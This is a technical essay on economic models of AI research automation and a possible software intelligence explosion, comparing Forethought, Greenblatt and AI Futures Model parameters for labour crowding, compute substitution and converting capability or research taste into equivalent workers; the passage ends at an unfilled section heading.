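In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would suffer if its researchers were fewer and slower, then argue that more and faster researchers should help by a similar amount. Each of their three imaginary companies has a total of 10 million chip-years of computing power for research (one chip-year is one H100, a widely used AI chip, running for a year).

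| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median for a leading AI company | typical of a leading company that hired quickly | comparable to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp, which gets one week and 50 times as many chips, represents a company whose staff think 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp involves a similar increase in thinking speed and a larger increase in the number of researchers, so he expects a speed-up of at least 10 times there too, with a best guess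 of about 20.

Forethought's parameters give almost the same results as Greenblatt's guesses. Fifty times the speed with five times the staff gives 50^0.5 × 5^0.3, or about 11, and fifty times both gives 50^0.5 × 50^0.3, or about 23. These figures leave out the higher quality of the staff, so Greenblatt's guesses are slightly more cautious than the formula. A power law has the same exponent in both directions, and the thought experiment assumes the same symmetry, so the agreement is not independent evidence for the formula.

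Greenblatt defends the symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. If they expected thinking at human speed to be nearly useless for research because experiments were the bottleneck, they would be wrong. Humans likewise have no obvious reason to think the benefits of extra speed stop at human speed.

One objection is that research practices have developed around the present balance of people and chips. If SlowCorp appeared overnight, it would do badly, because it would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no time for an ordinary training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would do better, because it would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. The intuition that SlowCorp would be crippled may therefore exaggerate how much labour matters.

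Another objection is that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that coordinating them might get harder faster than their number grows. The reader who raised this objection considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. If one group alone would have found one insight, 20 distinct insights from a thousand groups correspond to a λ of about 0.43, which is within the usual range.

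Greenblatt replied that the AI workers are faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Even with a λ of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as making the original workers 5 times as fast. Duplication reduces the gain from adding workers but doesn't affect the 50-fold increase in speed. In the formula, even if the extra copies contributed nothing, the extra speed would still make progress 7 times as fast with α at 0.5, or 3.7 times as fast with α at one third. So a sceptic who thinks the speed-up is close to 1 has to argue that faster thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments.

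### Whether labour can replace computing power

All the calculations above multiply labour by computing power, which implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case how far a company shifts from labour to computing power when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, the multiplicative formula is correct. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can eventually make up for a lack of additional computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computing power limits how much any amount of labour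 can achieve.

The value of σ changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. With computing power fixed, progress keeps accelerating if:

- λ > β, when σ is above 1
- λα > β, when σ is exactly 1
- β < 0, when σ is below 1

A negative β would mean that proportional improvements get easier to find as software advances. Even a constant human workforce would then produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

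The estimate of σ depends on how computing power is measured. It is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) using the raw amount available for research, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18) using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

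Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight, λ is 0.6, and a company gets 10,000 times as many workers but no more computing power. The multiplicative formula makes progress 16 times as fast. With σ at 2.58 the factor is about 130, and with σ at zero there is no speed-up. The choice of σ therefore changes the result far more than the choice among the values of λ that modellers use. The AI Futures Model assumes a σ of about 0.87, which is below 1, so even unlimited coding labour produces a finite speed-up. The 90% range for that speed-up is 2 to about 200 times.

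Both results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour. But their largest models also grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive relative to labour, which suggests that they could not easily use labour instead.

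Each estimate is open to doubt. Controlling for the size of the largest training runs changed σ enormously, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. But the estimate based on near-frontier experiments depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, so once they control for training compute, relative prices can explain only headcount.

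The sample is also small, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu say their conclusions are qualitatively unchanged in several alternative tests. However, another way of calculating the price of computing power lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is below the threshold of 1, but only by about one standard error.

The near-frontier measure also matters for Forethought's argument that better algorithms would let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. If a company uses every efficiency gain to build a more capable model, the experiments needed to improve that model grow too, so the chips can run no more of them than before. The company could avoid this by no longer enlarging its biggest models, but it would then learn less from its experiments about larger systems.

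Whitfill and Wu leave estimating λ for future work. They also treat all labour as the same. AI companies could hire more people during these years, but not people who thought 30 times as fast, so even a reliable σ from this period would mainly describe the effect of adding more researchers. Faster or more capable researchers might be better at choosing which experiments to run.

### What p changes once r is fixed

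Forethought treats p as less important than its other main parameters, but for a given r, p determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. The pace of progress doubles after 1/[p(1 − 1/r)] doublings of software, which is 6/p doublings when r is 1.2.

| p | Implied β at r = 1.2 | Software doublings until the pace doubles, r = 1.2 | Same, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.125 | 40 | 11 |
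| 0.3 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.8 |

If software doubles every three months before full automation and eight times as fast afterwards, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, the pace would double after about 11 months with p at 0.15, five and a half months with p at 0.3, and under three months with p at 0.6.

In Forethought's simulation, however, r falls towards zero as software approaches its ceiling, which is 44 doublings away in the median case. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 by the eighth doubling, so the pace of progress never doubles. The pace peaks at only 8%, 16% or 36% above its starting level for p of 0.15, 0.3 or 0.6 respectively. Most of the speed in such a run comes from the initial factor of 8. A high p makes a large difference only if r starts well above 1, as in the last column.

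A higher p does not always help. If r is 0.8, progress slows down. Its pace halves after 27 software doublings when p is 0.15, but after only 7 when p is 0.6. Raising p while keeping r fixed requires raising β too, so extra workers are more useful but each improvement makes the next one even harder to find.

Davidson and Houlden keep r fixed in this way because the historical evidence is about r. If they instead kept β at 0.25 and changed only λ, then λ would determine whether progress slows down or accelerates. With α at 0.5, progress slows down when λ is 0.4 (r = 0.8) and accelerates when λ is 0.7 (r = 1.4). Both values of λ are within the range that modellers consider reasonable.

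Changing λ alone can also move forecasts of when AI will automate the economy. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that in Davidson's earlier takeoff model, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years under the best-guess settings, which otherwise put it in 2040. More aggressive settings put full automation in 2027, and the same change delays it by only two years because there is less research left to slow down.

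## How are capability gains converted into effective workers?

The exponents above apply to numbers of workers, but better software also produces systems that think faster or have better ideas. A modeller has to express these gains as a number of workers to include them in the law of motion.

Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would. Suppose a company replaces its AI researchers with a better model, runs the same number of copies, and finds that research goes 50% faster. If p is 0.3, the company would have needed 3.9 times as many copies of the old model to get the same speedup (1.5^(1/0.3)), so its software has doubled almost twice.

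The rule treats thinking speed the same way. With α at 0.5, copies that think twice as fast make research 1.41 times as fast. Achieving the same speedup by adding copies would take 3.2 times as many. A doubling of thinking speed therefore counts as about 1.7 doublings of software.

Because extra copies speed up research so little, the conversion magnifies errors. Overestimating a better model's effect on the pace of research by 10% makes the number of equivalent copies 37% too high.

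### How much a more capable model is worth

Most records of software progress track training efficiency, so Forethought has to convert those gains into doublings of software. It estimates that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a more capable model, is worth two doublings of software, or four times as many copies. Its evidence comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7 doublings, and from studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. It gives more weight to the experiments.

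Each figure is the sum of two parts. The larger part is the number of times that output per unit of running compute doubles when training compute doubles, which is about 1.2 in the experiments and 2 in the human studies. Forethought then adds half a doubling to account for the compute needed to run the model. A developer with twice the training compute would normally train a model about 1.4 times as large, which takes 1.4 times as much compute to run. A developer who gets the same benefit from a better algorithm doesn't need that extra compute.

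Forethought's paper doesn't name the experiments, but the figure of 1.2 matches a result from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The Hex programs used a trained network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. Ten times as much compute in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, each doubling of training compute could replace 1.18 doublings of compute during play. Rounding this to 1.2 and adding the half gives 1.7.

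This result could be too low for AI research, because a program that searches for longer is more like a researcher with more time to think than like a larger team. If thinking time isn't subject to the crowding penalty, fifteen times as much of it has the same effect as about 90 times as many copies when λ is 0.6, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to about 2.5. But the trade-off between training and thinking may be quite different in research, because a Hex program can work out exactly what follows from each move, whereas a researcher often has to run an experiment to find out.

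The human estimate starts with productivity studies, which can show how much more work an abler person does. The modeller must then decide how much extra training compute would produce the same difference in ability between two AI systems. People have no direct equivalent of training compute, so this step needs a biological proxy, and the available proxies give large and uncertain effects. In a separate rough calculation, Forethought equates a doubling of the computation in a human's lifetime learning with about 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, so a tenfold increase would be worth more than six standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates two to six per tenfold increase from the correlation between brain size and IQ, but only about one from language models. If the human estimate of 2.5 relies on a similar proxy, it is probably too high for AI.

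### From pace to copies

The conversion factor also follows from two elasticities. Let m be the number of times the pace of research doubles when effective training compute doubles and the number of copies stays the same. Multiplying effective compute by E then multiplies the pace by E^m, and multiplying the number of copies by N multiplies it by N^p. The two changes are equally useful when

E^m = N^p, and therefore N = E^(m/p)

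So one doubling of effective training compute is worth m/p doublings of copies.

In an online discussion, Davidson calculated that, under his median assumptions, each tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast. This gives an m of 0.6, because 10^0.6 is about 4. Dividing by a p of 0.3 gives the factor of 2 again, which shows that he used p rather than λ. Dividing by λ, which is 0.6, would have given a factor of 1, and doubling effective training compute would have been worth no more than doubling the number of copies.

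Davidson then checked the figure of 4 against other evidence. He combined a survey of AI researchers about the value of top research talent with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates an average expert from a top one. He first got 1.5 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A reader pointed out that he had used the survey answer for replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers (2.5) instead of the one for replacing median researchers with top ones (6.25). Davidson corrected the result to 2.2.

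Both results can be reconstructed. Forethought assumes elsewhere that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a system's rank by a factor of 20, so going from 1,000th to first takes 2.3 tenfold increases. Spread evenly over those increases, a total gain of 6.25 is a factor of 2.2 per tenfold increase, and a total gain of 2.5 is a factor of 1.5.

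The corrected figure changes one of Davidson's conclusions. He had remarked that doubling effective compute seemed to be worth less than doubling the number of copies, which he thought must be wrong. With the original figure of 1.5, the factor is only 0.6, which fits his remark. With the corrected figure of 2.2, it is about 1.1, so doubling effective compute is worth slightly more than doubling the number of copies. That is still only a little over half of Forethought's factor of 2.

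Much of the remaining gap may come from how Greenblatt divides the benefits of effective compute. As Davidson noted, the 20-fold improvement in rank is only part of the gain, because Greenblatt also allows for three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the extra copies and speed multiply the pace by about 1.55. Combined with the factor of 2.2 from quality, the total multiplier is 3.4, which gives a conversion factor of about 1.8. This assumes that a company could trade the extra copies and speed for an equally useful improvement in quality.

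### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought uses the factor mainly to estimate r. It starts from 1.4, the older estimate for computer vision, and adjusts that figure five times.

| Adjustment | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training efficiency makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | × 3/4 | 3 |
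| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI fully automates research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 1.45 covers fine-tuning, better prompts and the software tools around a model. In an earlier version of the calculation, Davidson put this effect between nothing and a doubling, and 1.45 is near the middle of that range. He thought these techniques might allow much faster thinking, but might also run into limits if the underlying model stayed the same. The adjustment is correct only if research effort on these techniques grew no faster than effort in the rest of the field. Otherwise it includes the benefits of that work but not all the effort that produced them.

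The reduction from 4 to 3 corrects for the bias from growing computing power. Forethought keeps the correction fairly small because the most informative experiments are about as large as training a leading model, and the number of these that a company can run has hardly increased. A reduction of a quarter is correct in the steady-growth formula, with labour and experiments weighted equally, if the supply of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, as in the earlier example, the final r would be 0.8.

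The next reduction concerns the scale of the hardware. As companies acquired more chips, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. In a software intelligence explosion, that source of progress would disappear. To estimate its size, Forethought compares two records of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months for systems that reach one fixed level of performance, so its figure includes less of the benefit from growing scale. Forethought acknowledges that this doesn't quite measure progress on fixed hardware, because the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of performance shrinks over time. Progress on a constant stock of hardware might be slightly faster.

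The last adjustment applies the simulation's steady decline in r to the years before full automation. With the limits of software about ten tenfold improvements away, an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 with each one. Forethought expects one such improvement every two years, or three by 2030, so it subtracts 0.51. Davidson's earlier version multiplied 0.17 by six instead of three, perhaps because he counted years, and got 1.02. He then reduced this to about 0.5 to allow for improvements after training, but left a placeholder instead of giving the reason. Subtracting the full 1.02 would have left r at about 0.7, and progress would have slowed down.

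Without the capability factor, the same adjustments give an r of about 0.6. (The last reduction is smaller here because r loses a tenth of its value with each tenfold improvement.) Whether Forethought's central forecast is an acceleration or a slowdown therefore depends on the value of a more capable model. The figure of 1.7 from the small experiments gives an r of 1.0, and the 2.5 from the human studies gives 1.5. Davidson's cross-check gives 0.7 for quality alone, and about 1.1 when the copies and speed are included.

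Forethought also estimates r from efficiency improvements alone, to see whether its conclusion depends on the conversion. It again starts from 1.4, then lowers the estimate to about 1 because a gain in training efficiency may reduce the compute needed to run a model by less than the compute needed to train it. If a developer can make a model half as large without loss of performance, running it takes half as much compute, but training it takes only a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less data. A fourfold gain in training efficiency may therefore bring only a twofold gain in running efficiency, although some improvements raise both equally. Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to run models with less compute, such as storing their numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

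Forethought considers this range of 1 to 2 broadly consistent with its main estimate of 1.2. But the range omits the table's three downward adjustments, which together multiply r by about 0.3 and would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. That reduction may be too large, since making an existing model run more efficiently probably depends less on large experiments. Even so, the efficiency-only estimate supports an acceleration much less strongly than its agreement with the main estimate suggests.

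The factor of 2 is also based on the assumption that the developer uses the whole gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model. If research speeds up, the developer may need to use some of the gain to shorten training runs, so that training does not become the bottleneck. Forethought models this by requiring the length of training to halve each time the pace of progress doubles, which takes one extra doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now takes six. The change barely affects Forethought's results, moving the probability of three years of AI progress within one year by about one percentage point.

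### How stronger crowding can raise r

If m stays fixed, a lower p makes a more capable model worth more workers. The table uses the adjustments above to show the effect on the conversion factor and r. These values are calculated from Forethought's assumptions; Forethought does not report them.

| p | Factor if m = 0.6 | r | Factor if m = 0.34 (Davidson's cross-check) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
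| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Stronger crowding therefore makes an acceleration more likely, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The reason is that a better model does not add to the crowd. If E is training efficiency and b is the difficulty exponent for efficiency, the feedback loop is

pace = constant × E^m × E^(−b)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than b. This condition does not include p, which matters only because nobody has measured b directly. Past data give the ratio p/b, which is about 0.6 after Forethought's adjustments, so a modeller who lowers p must also lower b. If extra researchers contribute little, past growth in the research workforce cannot have overcome much difficulty, so better models will not face much difficulty either.

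Davidson similarly argues that a lower λ reduces the value of past growth in the human workforce more than it reduces the gains from better algorithms, because part of those gains is faster thinking. He concludes that a lower λ makes a software intelligence explosion slightly more likely.

Whether m should stay fixed when p changes depends on the evidence used. The survey question was how much faster research would go, so the answers give m, and the modeller needs p to convert m into copies. The Hex experiments compare amounts of computing power, so they are closer to a direct measurement of the conversion factor. A modeller who takes the factor of 2 from them should keep it at 2 when p changes, which leaves r at 1.2. Forethought implicitly holds the factor fixed, because its simulations choose p and r independently. If its main evidence had been the survey, the simulations should have paired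 low values of p with high values of r.

### Greenblatt's conversion through cost and speed

Greenblatt has tried to do the conversion without putting any value on greater capability. He asks how much cheaper and faster existing AI workers become when algorithms improve. If workers become c times cheaper and s times faster, then by the earlier formula for exchanging copies for speed, their effective labour grows by a factor of

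c^λ · s^(1−λ)

Greenblatt uses a λ of 0.7. He guesses that reducing the cost of an existing level of capability is somewhat easier than improving the best model, so he assumes a twofold improvement in algorithms cuts that cost by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Speed improves less, because a model computes its layers one after another. A model with an eighth of the parameters (the numbers it learns in training) has roughly half as many layers, so he assumes speed rises with the cube root of the reduction in cost.

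The exponents then combine to 1.25 × (0.7 + 0.3/3) = 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency provides 1.8 times as many copies, each 1.3 times as fast, and so doubles effective labour. Greenblatt calls the round number a coincidence. He considers cost exponents from 0.5 to 2 plausible, which would give 0.4 to 1.6 doublings of labour for each doubling of efficiency. He thinks the result might be about 1.1 if developers chose the best mixture of cost, speed and quality.

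This 1 is not directly comparable with Forethought's 2, because Greenblatt's measure of labour already includes the crowding penalty. One doubling of his measure requires 1/0.7, or about 1.4, doublings of copies, so his conversion is about 1.4 in Forethought's unit, even though it leaves out any benefit from greater capability. The result is surprisingly high mainly because the cost exponent is 1.25. Forethought's reasoning about model size implies an exponent between 0.5 and 1 for the same quantity, before other savings.

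Greenblatt later raised his estimate. A commenter called deep had reworked his calculation of r and found a mistake (*All of deep's Comments + Replies*). Greenblatt accepted the correction and added that, after reading Davidson's arguments, he thought labour rises with about the square of algorithmic efficiency, so one doubling of efficiency gives two doublings of labour.

Squaring the efficiency gain doubles r from 0.9 to 1.8. Greenblatt assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, computing power for research fourfold and labour 1.6-fold. With weights of 0.4 for computing power and 0.6 for labour, research input grew about 2.3-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of research input. Multiplying this by the labour weight, because computing power would be fixed, gives an r of 0.9 before squaring.

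The increase in r to 1.8 may mix two units. Davidson's two doublings were of parallel labour, meaning copies. If Greenblatt was still using labour adjusted for crowding, two doublings of copies equal only 1.4 doublings of adjusted labour at a λ of 0.7, and r would be about 1.3. Progress would still accelerate, but much more slowly than with an r of 1.8.

### Copies, speed and quality

Greenblatt's analysis of effective compute for Redwood Research lists the benefits of a tenfold increase separately instead of converting them all into workers. He guesses that with each tenfold increase from better software, a company could run three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast, and improve their rank among human professionals 20-fold. For example, a system comparable to the 1,000th best software engineer would become comparable to the 50th best. He says this is one possible way to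 divide the gain, and not necessarily the best.

His two conversions are roughly compatible. With λ at 0.7, three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed supply 2.7 times as much effective labour. Under his conversion through cost and speed, the whole tenfold gain could have supplied 10 times as much. For the mixed division to be equally useful, the improvement in quality must be equivalent to multiplying effective labour by the remaining 3.7. With α at 0.5, that improvement would make research 1.9 times as fast, not far from the 2.2 in Davidson's cross-check. But both figures use Greenblatt's guess about rank, so their agreement is little evidence that the guess is right.

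Rank is awkward to use once a system is better than every human. Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining many Earths, so that a tenfold improvement beyond first place means matching the best person from ten Earths. He thinks this scale makes progress above the human range look too slow. He argues that the best Go program developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, yet it might use only a thousand to a hundred million times as much effective compute as the first program to beat the human champion.

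Greenblatt therefore prefers to measure capability in standard deviations within a profession, and estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 of them, along with the same extra copies and speed. In a profession of 2 million people, someone three standard deviations above the average ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. Someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the profession. Each further standard deviation is a larger proportional jump in rank. Greenblatt thinks rank may still be the better guide near the level of the best humans, because AI systems have historically taken longer to pass through that range than standard deviations would suggest.

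The estimate of 1.2 comes mostly from test scores. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that humans also take, with 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. The gain ranged from 0.5 on the SAT, a US university entrance exam, to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, the equivalent for postgraduate study. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics contest from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar gap between o1-preview and o1. The training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests a gain of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, but perhaps only one if the program is not allowed to search ahead.

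Exams and contests are an uncertain guide to research ability because their questions are short and have known answers, and because developers train models partly on similar material. An improvement of one standard deviation on an exam also need not improve research by the same amount as an improvement of one standard deviation among researchers. Greenblatt expects the value of extra ability to differ between fields and thinks it might diminish sharply just above the human range. He notes that in AI research the best people at a company seem much more productive than the median, which is some reason to expect further gains, at least for a while.

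He also suggests a method that does not use effective compute. Suppose AI systems take two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of perhaps three standard deviations. His median forecast for the first year after full automation is about five years' worth of progress, which at that rate would add 7.5 standard deviations. The effective compute method gives 7.2, because he equates five years' progress with a millionfold increase in effective compute and each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations. But the two-year figure is only illustrative, so this agreement isn't evidence either. The method will be more useful once AI systems have passed through that range, though anyone using it will have to allow for how much AI had already sped up research during those years.

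A millionfold increase would also give Greenblatt's AI workforce about a thousand times as many copies, thinking four times as fast. Forethought uses this division to illustrate its forecasts. Six years of AI progress would turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as humans, into 30 million thinking 120 times as fast as humans. They would surpass the best human expert by almost three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

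Forethought's unit expresses the same millionfold increase as a single number. The increase is about 20 doublings, and each counts as two doublings of the number of copies, so the total is equivalent to a trillion times as many workers. The extra copies and speed in Greenblatt's breakdown account for a factor of about 10,000 of that, and the remaining factor of 100 million represents better thinking.

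Davidson does not believe that a trillion ordinary researchers could do what this number implies. He estimates the value of a small improvement in ability, which a moderate number of extra workers could plausibly match, and assumes that each further improvement of that size speeds up research by the same proportion. If one step makes research 1.5 times as fast and is worth three times as many workers, ten steps make it 58 times as fast and count as 59,000 times as many workers. As long as most of the counted workers represent greater ability rather than actual copies, the forecast depends on whether the tenth step helps as much as the first, not on whether 59,000 times as many people could produce the same result.

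## How do models measure capability as research taste?

The AI Futures Model has a separate measure of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It multiplies the yield of every experiment by this measure, rather than converting a better researcher into a number of ordinary ones. Extra coders, by contrast, mainly help a company run experiments sooner. The model applies the crowding penalty to coding labour but not to taste.

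### From coding to experiments

The model divides coding into many tasks, and AI takes over a growing share of them as effective compute rises. The share reaches 100% at the Automated Coder milestone, when an AI system could do the work of a company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. The modellers estimate when this will happen by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

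If G is the human and AI labour spent on a task, total coding labour is

L = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)

Because the exponents are negative, the tasks with the least labour limit the total. If AI does half the tasks at negligible cost, the human coders can concentrate on the other half, and total coding labour becomes 2.8 times as large. If AI does 90% of the tasks, total coding labour becomes 32 times as large. The model then takes the square root to allow for crowding, which reduces the multipliers to 1.7 and 5.6.

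Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company gets through:

X = [w · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing power for experiments, w is its weight, and ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, a fixed supply of chips limits how much extra coding labour can increase the number of experiments. The modellers put that limit between 2 and about 200 times, a range with a geometric mean of about 20. With a limit of 20, a hundred times as much coding labour produces only 2.1 times as many experiments, and ten thousand times as much produces 3.9 times as many.

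Research taste, T, multiplies the result:

dS/dt = T · X · S^(1−β)

E = (computing power for training) · S

Doubling taste therefore doubles the pace of progress, no matter how many coders and chips the company has. Better software raises effective compute, E, which improves the taste of the next AI system and closes the feedback loop.

| Quantity | Default |
|---|---|
| Exponent on coding labour (λ) | 0.5 |
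| Exponent on computing power for experiments | 0.65 |
| Exponent for combining coding tasks | −2 |
| Exponent for combining coding with computing power (ρ) | −0.155 |
| Taste of the median researcher | 1 |
| Taste at the 99.9th percentile | 3.70 |
| Doublings of AI taste per doubling of effective compute (m) | 0.248 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.315 |

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected two charts in its account of the model, which made the forecasts slightly slower. It announced no change to these equations or defaults at the time.

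### The scale

The model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations higher and has a taste of 3.70, so one standard deviation is worth

3.70^(1/3.09) ≈ 1.53

A researcher two standard deviations above the median gets 2.3 times as much progress from each experiment as the median researcher does.

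AI systems move up the same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. At the default exponent m of 0.248, a tenfold increase multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.77, which is about 1.35 standard deviations. The modellers estimated this slope from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various measures. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 standard deviations, based mostly on test scores, is close but depends on the same kind of evidence.

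The figure of 1.77 is also lower than the 2.2 in Davidson's corrected cross-check. Davidson's number covers all the skills of top researchers, including engineering. If he had used only the part due to taste, the same calculation would have given about 1.7.

For the company as a whole, the model uses average taste. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the better ones stay. The scale implies the following averages for a company that starts with human researchers only:

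| Taste of the AI system | Company average | Gain over human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (one standard deviation below the median) | 1.11 | 1.02 times |
| 1 (median) | 1.23 | 1.12 times |
| 1.53 (one above) | 1.59 | 1.46 times |
| 2.33 (two above) | 2.34 | 2.1 times |
| 3.70 (99.9th percentile) | 3.70 | 3.4 times |

AI taste therefore has little effect on the company's average taste until it passes the median researcher's. After that, the average rises almost as fast as the AI system's taste.

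### What the researchers said

Most of the evidence about the size of the human range comes from a few AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the AI Futures Model, had already asked about this range for an earlier forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person.

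The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing them. For research taste alone, the median was 3.25 times, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and other skills if the two parts multiply.

The factor per standard deviation depends on how rare the best person is. An answer of 3.25 implies a factor of 1.46 if that person is the best of 1,000 researchers, and 1.66 if they are the best of 100. The model's factor of 1.53 is between the two.

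The modellers also checked the lognormal shape against answers from twelve people. They compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. A lognormal distribution implies a ratio of 1. The median answer gave 1.01 for a population of 1,000 and 0.95 for a population of 100. The modellers warn against putting much weight on this result, but it is some evidence that returns to taste do not decline near the top of the human range.

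Both samples are tiny, and the people in the first were the modellers' friends. No respondent has seen a company in which everyone is as good as the best person. Their impressions of top colleagues may also reflect advantages that not everyone could have at once, such as first choice of projects or a larger than average share of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite large differences in pay at AI companies as further evidence, though pay also reflects engineering skill and competition between employers.

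The comparison with an all-median staff is the right one for a scale on which the median researcher is 1. But a company's actual staff already includes its best people, so replacing that staff with top researchers would bring a smaller gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland put this gain at 2.5 times, which is their own estimate rather than a survey answer. They assumed that the replacement achieves half of the full 6.25-fold improvement over an all-median staff, measured in doublings, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

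### Converting taste into workers

By the earlier conversion from pace to copies, a g-fold gain in taste is worth as much as N times as many researchers, where

N = g^(1/p)

A researcher at the 99.9th percentile is therefore worth 78 median researchers if p is 0.3, but only about 9 if p is 0.6.

| Improvement | Effect on pace | Equivalent increase in workers, p = 0.3 | Same, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
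| One standard deviation of taste | 1.53 | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Actual staff to all top, all skills | 2.5 | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| All median to all top, taste only | 3.25 | 51 times | 7.1 times |
| Median to 99.9th percentile, taste only | 3.70 | 78 times | 8.8 times |
| All median to all top, all skills | 6.25 | 450 times | 21 times |

Confusing the two staff comparisons matters because, at a p of 0.3, using 6.25 instead of 2.5 raises the number of equivalent workers from 21 to 450 times the original staff.

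In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that a 30-fold increase in the number of researchers alone would make progress 3 times as fast, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6. This implies a p of about 0.32 (range 0.12 to 0.53), close to Forethought's median of 0.3. Across that range of p, a 3.70-fold gain in taste is equivalent to having anywhere from 12 to about 58,000 times as many workers. People who agree about the value of better taste can therefore give very different numbers of equivalent workers.

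The AI Futures Model has no single value of p, because each further increase in coding labour helps less. If unlimited coding labour can multiply the number of experiments by at most 20, matching a 3.70-fold gain in research taste takes about 6,600 times as much coding labour. If the limit is 2, no amount of coding labour can match that gain.

### Why crowding does not reduce the value of taste

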